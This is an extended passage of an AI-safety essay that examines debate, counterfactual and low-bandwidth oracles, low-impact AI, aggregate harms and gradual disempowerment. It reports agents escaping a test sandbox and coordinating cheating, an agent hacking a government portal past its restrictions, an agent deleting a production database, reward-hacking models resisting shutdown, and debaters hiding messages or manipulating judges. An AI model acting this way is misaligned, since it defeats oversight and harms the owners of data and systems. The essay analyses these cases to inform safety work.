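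Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He can give each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37 per cent, so the conclusion looks doubtful. To defend it, Alice must show that one of his figures is clearly wrong. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she has no good way to choose which figure to challenge.

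Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all 100 steps are sound, 99 per cent for each is nearly right, so Alice gains little by disputing it, but her conclusion still looks doubtful. The method therefore needs stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities change slightly. Alice has to find only one stable argument for her claim, but if none exists, she loses even when she is right.

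The main theorem behind this method originally contained an error because an early version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one claim is given others. Three of the authors later found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it. Like OpenAI's failed First Proof attempt, the original proof was wrong even though its authors had believed it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains stability more intuitively. Imagine that a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing her. With 16 such attempts, his chance rises to about 99 per cent.

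But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses. This rule seems reasonable when people have to judge each paper, since they will probably misjudge at least one.

Debate saves a lot of checking when each paper's claims rest on further papers. With five levels like the first example, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 (1 in 4^5) chance of finding a false claim in one debate. A few thousand debates would probably expose Alice, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. The authors also prove that no method that uses human judgement only for verdicts can do much better.

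These guarantees are real progress, but they assume that people judge the final, simple claims correctly. We also don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. Kovařík's question about the future of the universe may well have none, because small disagreements about what is valuable could change the answer.

### How much harm these error rates allow

Rearranging the previous section's threshold shows how much harm a given error rate allows. If p is the probability of a bad answer, the most harm a bad answer can do, H, must be less than (1 − p)/p times the most good a good answer can do, B. The experiments give a rough idea of how much harm this limit allows.

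| Kind of question | Bad answers | H must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| Competition-style mathematics, AI trained with debate | 25.3% | 3.0 × B |
| Scientific claims, individual human judge after a debate | 42.4% | 1.4 × B |
| Expert questions on which two AIs disagree, weak AI judge after a debate | 50.8% | 1.0 × B |

The researchers chose difficult questions, and better models will make fewer mistakes on them. But the figures are too far from what a high-stakes question requires for modest improvements to be enough. If the harm from a bad answer could be a thousand times the benefit of a good one, p would have to be below about 0.1 per cent.

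A theorem whose proof a computer has checked easily meets that standard, as long as people have read the statement carefully. They can then rely on it however much depends on it, so they don't need to limit the answer's impact. The same is true of software if someone has specified exactly what it must do and a computer has checked a proof that it does so. Ordinary tests justify less confidence, because an untested input may still cause a failure.

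For questions that need human judgement, nobody has shown that debate makes bad answers rare enough to drop the limits on their consequences. For many of the most important questions, such as whether a new AI is safe to release, nobody can measure the error rate, because there are no known correct answers to compare with.

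## Whether a minor question can have an answer with major effects

If nobody can measure how often an AI gives bad answers, users can still try to limit the harm a bad answer would do them. This works only if the answer has no effects except through its intended use. But an answer might also manipulate the person who reads it, or change the thing it was supposed to report. The AI might do damage while working on the question, before anyone reads the answer. And if developers later train an AI on the answer, they may change how it behaves on far more important questions.

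### Manipulating the judge

In their original paper on debate, Irving and colleagues accepted that a strong enough AI with bad aims might talk a person into doing something dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI and another played its supervisor. The person playing the AI persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. These were games between people, so they are weak evidence about what an AI could do to a wary judge.

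Asking only minor questions gives little protection against a debater who could hack the judge. A debate about chairs exposes the judge to as much persuasive text as a debate about a power grid, so the debater could hack the judge in either. The judge may even be less alert when the question is minor.

Irving and colleagues proposed keeping each statement in a debate short. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to hack a human judge, so a debater would need many. The opponent speaks between these sentences and can win by pointing out the attempt. This works if the opponent notices it while the judge is still willing to listen.

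They also hoped that people might spot early hacks from the results. For example, a debater that was learning to hack the judge might start to win every time it spoke first. That sign would come too late if the first successful hack freed the AI.

Irving and colleagues did not solve an underlying problem. Debate could be safe because the debaters stay honest throughout training, or because it can correct a debater that suddenly turns on the judge. If safety depends only on the debaters' honesty, one large lapse might be enough to make the whole arrangement fail. Irving and colleagues thought that rewarding both debaters for honesty would make things worse, because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could agree on lies that fit together.

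The Google DeepMind experiment with trained debaters gives some evidence that an opponent can restrain a manipulator. However, the judge was a language model, and the critic also found ways to mislead the judge.

### True statements that carry a second message

A debater can influence the judge on another matter while arguing honestly and winning fairly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater also picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The verdict is correct, but the judge now also has a view about who is to blame, which nobody had asked the debaters to settle.

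A minor question can have an answer with major effects because most questions have more than one good answer, or more than one good argument for the same answer. Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a search through a long list in which some entries are marked and any marked entry is a correct answer. Suppose one half of the list holds three times as many marked entries as the other, and an observer does not know which half that is. A program that searches at random and reports the first marked entry it finds is always right, but its answer also lets the observer bet at odds of three to one that the entry comes from the fuller half. A program that can choose where to look could also use its choice of half to send a message about something unrelated.

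They describe such a debater as having two objectives. The task objective is to win. The latent objective is whatever else the debater wants from the exchange. Among all the strategies that win often enough, it picks the one that does most for the latent objective. To work out how much it could get away with, they analysed an existing form of debate with cross-examination:

1. The debaters break a long piece of reasoning into T steps, each of which ends in a yes or a no.
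2. At each step, Alice reports the probability of a yes. A random draw that neither debater controls then settles the step, using her figure.
3. Bob can object to a figure. The judge checks only that figure, and Alice loses if it is too far out.
4. If Bob never objects, the last step gives the verdict.

Suppose Alice knows a yes-or-no fact that has nothing to do with the question. She adds a small amount, Δ, to every figure if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Let d be a number, at least 150, that grows with how sensitive the verdict is to errors in single steps. Holland and colleagues proved that if Δ is below 1/(16d) and Bob plays honestly, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be if every figure were exact.

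Meanwhile, the information she gives away grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off. Doubling the number of steps doubles the leak, and doubling the bias quadruples it. Similarly, you can learn almost nothing from one toss of a slightly bent coin about which way it is bent, but you can find out with enough tosses.

With d = 150, Alice can safely use a bias of 0.0004, reporting 50.04 per cent where the truth is 50. Δ²T then reaches 1 after 6.25 million steps. No person would follow a debate that long, and checking a single disputed figure in this version takes about 20 million samples of the judge's opinion. The theorem therefore shows that accurate statements and a correct verdict cannot rule out that a debate gives much away, but it does not show that a ten-round debate about chairs would do so. Debaters who use ordinary language also have far more freedom than Alice has in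 the fourth decimal place. The paper does not measure how much they could do with it.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob object to a consistent bias as well as to a single bad figure, because honest errors tend to cancel over many steps and a deliberate bias does not. If the judge can review the last W steps together, a debater with a bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. With d = 150 and W = 10,000, this catches biases as small as about a sixth of the old limit. But the judge has to check 10,000 steps instead of one, and the guarantee covers only this way of sending a message.

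### Right answers that lead people wrong

Their results concern how much a debate reveals, not whether it misleads anyone. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for people misled by an AI's wording. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each participant chose an answer, read an AI's analysis and could then choose again.

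The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but 2.81 per cent of responses, averaged over eight models, changed from right to wrong. Bad advice explains only some of these changes. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3 per cent switched to a wrong one when the AI was wrong, and 5.6 per cent did so when the AI was right.

One participant correctly reasoned that a patient with earwax could hear well and had no other problems, but dropped that answer because the AI mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, in which people give a possible harm too much weight.

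Some participants might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. No model in this study was trying to mislead anyone, and an AI that tried might exceed 5.6 per cent. But these people made a single wrong choice in a multiple-choice test, which is very different from being persuaded to release an AI.

Users can guard fairly well against both kinds of manipulation by showing people less. Holland and colleagues mention restricting access to the transcript, shortening the exchange and making the reported figures less precise. A buyer who sees only a supplier's name from a list of permitted answers sees very little that could manipulate them. Debate cannot restrict information that much, because somebody has to judge the arguments, but the judge can be someone who is unable to do much harm. A company could pick a judge with no access to its bank account or computers and pass on only the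 verdict.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can have large effects even if it persuades people only of what it plainly states. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) give the example of an AI that is rewarded for predicting share prices accurately. It forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, they stop dealing with the company, which then goes bankrupt, making the forecast accurate and earning the AI its full reward.

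The AI only needs to learn that some forecasts come true because people believe them, and need not bear the company any ill will. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the AI in effect chooses between them, and accuracy gives it no reason to choose the one people would prefer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this motive. As in Wei Dai's contest entry, a random event occasionally hides the answer, and only hidden answers can earn a reward. An automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened in the world. If people are going to read the answer, the system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero.

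The oracle therefore does best by writing whatever would be most accurate if nobody read it. It gains nothing from a forecast that bankrupts a company, because a hidden forecast cannot have that effect. It also gains nothing from a message that persuades the reader to set it free, because the episode has ended by then. Everitt and colleagues drew a causal diagram of this design and likewise concluded that what happens in the real world after people read the answer cannot affect the reward.

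The reward has to make honest forecasting the AI's best strategy. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest reward, on average, for reporting the true expected value. The simplest one subtracts the square of the error from the reward. If a share is equally likely to be worth £10 or £20, the best forecast under this rule is £15.

They tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. When nobody read the forecast, the companies made fixed profits that ranged from 0 to 25. When people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a forecast of 6, its profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

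During training, the oracle's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its error on the forecasts that people read did not, because it was predicting a world in which they had not read them. An oracle that earned its reward on published forecasts would behave differently. By the same formula, it would be exactly right if it forecast 10.5:

| Forecast | Profit once people have read it | Error |
|---|---|---|
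| 6 (counterfactual oracle) | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 (oracle rewarded on published forecasts) | 10.5 | 0 |

The less accurate oracle is safer here because it has no incentive to look for forecasts that influence the world. But its forecast still raised the profit from 6 to 7.8. The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause large effects but doesn't limit the effects themselves. Anyone who wants small effects must also consider who will see the answer. A bad forecast might bankrupt a company if a million investors believe it, but not if the only believer is one investor with £100.

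The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides one answer in 100, it takes 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 answers the oracle can learn from. Questions must also be precise enough for a machine to score the answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer disappears. If the first oracle foresees that they will ask, its forecast would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and the motive that the design was meant to remove could return.

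In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds a counterfactual oracle as part of a wider approach in which an AI works out the best action for a deliberately altered model of the world and then takes that action in the real world.

A low-bandwidth oracle lacks this protection because people always read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise using it for questions where announcing the answer does not change which answer is best, such as what tomorrow's weather will be. If the oracle is instead asked which of ten unknown songs will become a hit, announcing a song may be enough to make people listen to it. The oracle could then decide which musician gets rich, even though all ten titles are harmless.

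### The damage an AI can do while it works

Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware has an older version, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook credits to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky suggested that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers for the job.

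The trouble comes from a goal that puts no limit on effort. More computing power makes success more likely, and the goal gives the program no reason to leave the power stations alone. The same would be true of many other goals, because computers, energy and freedom from interference are useful for almost anything. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If this idea is right, judging a question by its answer overlooks what might be the largest danger, which is what the program does to find the answer.

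The Riemann hypothesis has now been proved with an AI's help, and no catastrophe followed. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge steered an internal version of Claude towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The next day, the result was certified by the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics. Their tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, which addresses the risk of proving the wrong claim. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

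Neither International Business Times Australia nor Understanding AI reports that Claude took any resources it had not been given. That is a reassuring result on the same question Minsky used in his thought experiment. But Minsky imagined an AI that ran short of computing power and had a way to get more, and the result doesn't settle what an AI would do in that situation.

A closer case was a hacking test that OpenAI ran on AI agents in 2026. Nothing outside the test depended on the agents' answers. Some of the tasks mistakenly had no legitimate solution. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that more than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds broke out of the test environment and attacked outside systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents had worked hard to get better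 internet access because it might be useful.

### Routine tasks that went badly wrong

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unlike in the hacking test, its task did not call for hacking. It was researching public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the research was part of an internal test of the agent's abilities. When the portal blocked some of the information it was looking for, the agent got around the restrictions, read files that were not public and wrote other files to an internal server.

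According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the portal held only aggregated figures, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Still, the government set up a task force, and the prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI had not told Australia what had happened until September.

Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes two similar attempts in May by OpenAI agents told to collect data. One tried to get photographs of a historic tuberculosis treatment centre from a university's digital library. When it failed, it looked for weaknesses in the site, could not get in and flooded the university's server with requests. The other probed a public statistics site in much the same way.

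These questions had very low stakes. The worst wrong answer would have put a false figure or the wrong photograph into a test report, so L, the largest loss a bad answer could cause, was close to zero. The harm was unrelated to L because it happened before there was any answer to use.

An agent can also do great damage on a small task without bypassing any barrier. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to pick up their cars.

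The agent had been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test system. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, adds that a three-month-old backup survived. The company's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. A single command could erase the data without confirmation, and the recent backups were stored in the same place as the data.

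All of these AIs were agents, which can search, run code and use other people's computers. Someone who relies on low-impact questions can fairly reply that the incidents are not evidence against a system with no tools. Everitt and colleagues list it as an advantage of question-answering systems that they do not act on the world directly or plan far ahead.

The reply is sound, but it applies to fewer products than it seems to. In June, OpenAI's agent was researching what was, in substance, a question about public spending. Many assistants that look like oracles to their users now search the web and run programs before they answer. Whether a system is an oracle depends on what it can do while it works, which can't be inferred from the form of the request.

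Users who want the protection of an oracle therefore have to take the tools away. They can give the AI the documents it needs and a fixed amount of time and computing power, and keep it on machines with no outside connection, as in Buhl and colleagues' plan for the agent copy. The drawback is that the AI cannot look up anything they forgot to provide.

If the job does need tools, narrow permissions would help, but a restriction that stops a careless agent may not stop a persistent one. PocketOS could have prevented its loss with a confirmation step and separate backups. The Medicare portal did have restrictions, but Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

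### What harmless tasks can teach an AI

A user may ask a trivial question, read the answer and forget it. But if developers train a model on such answers, the training can affect its answers to every later question.

Mia Taylor and colleagues studied this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They collected more than a thousand harmless examples of an assistant gaming the method used to score its work, all on small tasks such as writing a poem or simple code. For instance, if the scorer was going to count certain words, the assistant stuffed its answer with them.

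They then trained several models to imitate the examples. The models exploited scoring rules in new settings and tended to choose graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

The researchers deliberately filled the training data with cheating, so the experiment does not show that ordinary minor tasks have this effect. But it does show that the importance of a task is a poor guide to the consequences of training a model on it.

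*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, goes further, since its training data contained nothing a reader would object to. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. After this training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent.

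The method also worked with traits worse than a harmless fondness for owls. When the numbers came from a model trained to misbehave, the second model began to misbehave too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. No judge could have caught this by reading the answers, and a list of permitted answers would not have helped, because every item on it would have been a number.

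The effect appeared when both models started from the same original model, and generally vanished when they came from different families. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by not training a model on the output of related models, although that output is often the cheapest and most convenient data they have.

Users who never let anyone train on the answers avoid this route altogether, but people who think low stakes help only in combination with training can't do this. If the shop's staff give a high score to a false answer about a kettle, the model may learn not only to repeat the mistake but also to give answers that scorers like, and it may carry that habit into its other work. The price of a refund doesn't include that harm. Developers who retrain on minor tasks would need to test the model on serious ones as well.

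## Whether many small effects add up to a large one

Even if each answer affects only the question it was meant to settle, people will ask many questions, and the losses from bad answers will add up. The benefits will add up too, so the accumulated losses alone are no reason to stop asking. If one question has an expected gain of B − p × L, a thousand like it have a thousand times that gain, so if one is worth asking, all of them normally are.

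The combined effect of many answers becomes a separate danger when harm grows faster than the number of answers. This may happen when several answers combine into something harmful that none of them contains, or when together they push a system past the point where it fails.

### Two safe halves of a dangerous message

Armstrong and O'Rourke's pair of oracles is the simplest case of answers combining to cause harm. Each oracle supplies half of a ten-bit answer by choosing from 32 vetted options. Both have a motive to build a dangerous message, because each would get more reward if the joined halves got them released than it would for a correct half.

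The users can remove this motive by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, because the first oracle then has nothing to gain from what the second one writes. They also check the second half before combining the two. If both halves are correct, the whole message is the right answer, and neither oracle could have made it anything else.

Only some questions let users check the first oracle's answer before they ask the second. If a building has an electrical fault and 32 circuits with 32 sockets each, an electrician can confirm that the first oracle named the right circuit before anyone asks the second oracle for the socket. But if the ten bits are the combination to a safe, users cannot test one half without the other.

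A single vetted short list protects users whatever the oracle's goals are. Splitting an answer between two oracles also gives up part of this advantage, because safety then depends on the check and on each oracle pursuing only its own reward.

### A chain of short forecasts

The flaw that won cousin_it a prize in Armstrong's contest is also a problem of combination. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* calls it the "bucket chain" and says it arises when different oracles predict overlapping periods.

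Each oracle in the chain predicts what people will write while they are reading the next oracle's forecast. If each looks a week ahead, 520 forecasts cover ten years. Although each prediction is modest and accurate, together they let events a decade away, such as the emergence of a hostile AI, shape what people read today.

People could break the chain by never using one oracle during the period that another is predicting. Everyone would have to follow this rule, and anyone who broke it would be able to predict further ahead than their competitors. A careful user could therefore ask a harmless question and still receive a dangerous answer because of what other people had asked.

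### Half an asteroid each

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes getting a large benefit by combining AIs that each do very little. Each AI should do its task while leaving the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. It maximises u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures how far the world differs from one in which the AI stayed off, and μ sets how much that difference counts. One way to estimate R is to compare millions or billions of unrelated facts between the two worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange.

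This AI would be no help if an asteroid were heading for Earth, since saving the planet is an enormous change. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine two AIs aiming a laser at the asteroid:

1. One AI works out the horizontal coordinate and the other works out the vertical one.
2. Each cares only about what would happen if the other were switched off.
3. In that case the laser would miss for lack of a second coordinate, so giving a correct first one changes almost nothing and brings almost no penalty.
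4. Both AIs give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid.

The arrangement works only if neither AI can see the other. Two robots would notice each other, and Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behaviour would then become undefined.

The penalty would also allow two coordinates that aimed the laser at a city instead of an asteroid, because either one alone would miss. It discourages each AI from doing harm by itself, for example by escaping, but not from contributing to harm that needs both of them. Protection against such harm comes from the people who choose the target and from the AIs' lack of any motive to cause it.

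Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme example when they discuss letting the AIs act more freely. An AI might follow the rule that nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on. This rule has a low impact by the standard of an AI that considers only the first case. The rule looks artificial, but they found no easy way to exclude all such rules.

They also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact through their separate decisions. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what those others produce. This removes any reason to cooperate on something harmful, but it does not make an AI allow for what the others are doing. Suppose a lake can safely lose 1 million litres of water a day, and 10,000 AIs each run a factory that takes 1,000 litres a day. Each AI's own effect on the lake is small, but together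 they take 10 million litres a day, and the lake dries up without any of them having cooperated.

Armstrong and Levinstein call their solution a patch and say that a proof that no further problems exist would be much more useful. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of reasons to think it unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

### Decline in a thousand pieces

Christiano conceded a similar point about the low-stakes setting. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in small steps over thousands of days. Even there, he said, AI could cause huge trouble if people did not understand what it was doing, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces".

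If each piece reduces the remaining value by 0.1 per cent, a thousand pieces leave about 37 per cent of the original (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Few people would notice the loss from any one piece. Retraining would not help here, and neither would the O(ρk√T) bound that depends on it, because the scores would be wrong in the same way every time.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

Some evidence on the small effects of everyday answers comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might leave someone worse placed to run their own life. The conversation might give the person false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values.

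AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm, then looked for signs that the harm had happened. In a test against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, and Sharma and colleagues say their method does not give precise estimates.

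| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Typically, the user introduced a false idea, such as being under surveillance, and the AI agreed emphatically. The user then built on the idea and came back for more agreement. Some people went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In cases where people acted against their own values, they often sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written and regretted it immediately.

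The risk varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. A question about how to word a text message therefore belongs to a riskier group than many technical questions that seem more important.

### Multiplying a small rate by a large number

A rate of 0.048 per cent is about one conversation in 2,100. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. If each of those users had one conversation a week, and the rate were the same as for Claude, the number of conversations a week with signs of a newly adopted distorted belief would be

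800,000,000 × 0.00048 = 384,000,

or about 20 million a year.

This does not show that ChatGPT misleads 384,000 people a week. The rate was not measured on ChatGPT, which has different users and may respond to them differently. It also counts conversations rather than people, so one troubled person who returns every day would be counted many times. The study also had no comparison group, and some of these people might have found the same encouragement from a friend or on a website.

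The true figure could also be higher. Many people have more than one conversation a week. The method also detects harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, so it misses people who act on bad advice and never mention it again.

The calculation is even less informative about society as a whole. Hundreds of thousands of people might each be wrong about a different neighbour, illness or former partner, which would cause a great deal of private harm but would not necessarily push the country in any particular direction.

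### When every conversation pushes the same way

Someone could also set an AI to push everybody towards the same action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI tried to persuade some participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while others talked to an AI about something neutral for comparison. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

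The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, or roughly 13 to 20 extra signatures per hundred conversations.

A survey of opinions could easily miss the effect. The versions of the AI that changed people's views the most did not get the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies in the second experiment (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods). The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition and had not yet acted.

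Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they paid participants, and that it may otherwise be hard to get people to talk to a persuasive AI. Signing a petition also takes very little effort. The results show that small effects could add up quickly if somebody controlled many conversations and wanted the same thing from all of them. They do not show that ordinary assistants push their users towards anything, because the researchers told the AI to persuade.

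### Losing control without a takeover

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that small changes could add up to the loss of human control over society, even if no AI ever tried to seize it. They called this gradual disempowerment. For example, a company might replace a worker with a cheaper AI, or a minister might ask an AI for advice because the advice is good. Each choice is reasonable and makes little difference, but together they make the economy, culture and government depend less and less on people.

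This matters because societies serve people's interests partly out of need. A state that relies on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is critical of the argument overall, accepts a similar point about culture. Until now, an ideology that left people unable to work or stay alive tended to die out with them. If AIs did all the work, such an ideology could survive. The changes might also reinforce one another, for example if people with less money had less influence over the laws protecting what they had left.

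Davidson doubts that this would disempower everyone unless the AIs were also misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their users did not share. People would lose their wages but would still own companies and land, and AIs could invest on their behalf. Since only some people own much, Davidson expects power to become concentrated among fewer people. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and they would have strong reason to stop before they lost control themselves. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The estimate comes from notes that Davidson describes as very rough.

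Davidson also raises an objection that applies to slow harms in general. A gradual decline gives people time to understand what is going wrong and correct it with help from AI, whereas a sudden takeover might leave them no time to respond.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has little say in setting or spending them. They add that people who can work can recover from losing their savings, whereas people who live entirely on what they own depend on the state to protect it. The example of the king is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost power in ways people noticed, such as the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II.

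Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that in the stories of gradual decline, every feedback makes matters worse and the public hardly resists. People have resisted disruptive machines before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and different outcomes in different countries.

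People may resist and still fail, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The textile workers could also see the looms that threatened their jobs, whereas it would be harder to organise against thousands of small decisions to take an AI's advice, most of which seemed helpful at the time. Neither side has strong evidence, because nobody has yet observed the whole process.

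### What makes a sum harmful

Small effects that point in different directions mostly cancel out. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which changes the voter's mood and decides a very close election. They don't count this as high impact, because any small event could have tipped the result either way.

Suppose AIs influence a million voters, and each influence shifts the margin between two candidates by one vote. If the shifts favour either candidate at random, one candidate typically gains about 1,000 votes over the other. If 51 per cent of them favour the same candidate, the expected gain is 20,000. If all of them do, it is a million. Millions of people now use the same few models, so a slight shared bias could matter more than much larger errors by many separate advisers. Money wasted on bad answers doesn't cancel out in this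 way, but the total grows no faster than the number of questions.

A shared error does less damage if people notice it early. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, which gave developers something to learn from, but they were above average when users had adopted a distorted belief. Developers who trained a model on those ratings alone would encourage the distorted beliefs.

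Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that developers use to score answers in training. Its scores did little to encourage or discourage these harmful responses. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the AI or in who was using it or leaving ratings.

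Even when people notice an error, it may be too late to undo it. A thousand people who follow an AI's bad restaurant recommendations each have a disappointing evening, and they can go somewhere else next time. But if the AI persuades a thousand people to put their pensions into the same bad fund, they may not find out for twenty years, when it is too late to start saving again.

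## Whether the stakes of a question can be judged before it is asked

People can avoid high-stakes questions only if they can recognise them. This is the last of the three conditions for treating p × L as a ceiling, and some questions fail it because their stakes depend on the answer. One example is whether computers could factor large numbers (find the primes that multiply to give them) much faster than they do now. RSA, an encryption method used all over the internet, relies on factoring being slow. A "no" would confirm what banks already assume, but a "yes" with a practical method attached would let somebody read their messages.

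### A question whose stakes depend on its answer

Factoring records set in 2026 show how far apart the possible answers are. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition, an AI company, factored an 862-bit number in September, beating a record from 2020. AI agents helped write and tune the code, but the algorithm, the general number field sieve, was an old one. The computing would have cost about $414,000. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Claude and an Anthropic researcher found 16 days after Lu's result.

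The keys that protect real traffic usually have 2,048 bits. By the standard formula for the algorithm's running time, ignoring smaller terms, factoring an 896-bit key takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring an 862-bit key, and factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 90 billion times as much as the 862-bit key. At Lu's prices, factoring one 2,048-bit key would cost roughly $37 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output. Ivezic (2026) also concludes that ordinary computers cannot feasibly factor RSA-2048, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

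A better algorithm could change that, and AI has helped prove that, in a sense, better ones exist. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a method that makes no random choices can factor an n-bit number in at most C × 2^(n/k) steps for every positive whole number k, where C depends on k. A large k makes 2^(n/k) small, but the theorem puts no limit on how large C might then be.

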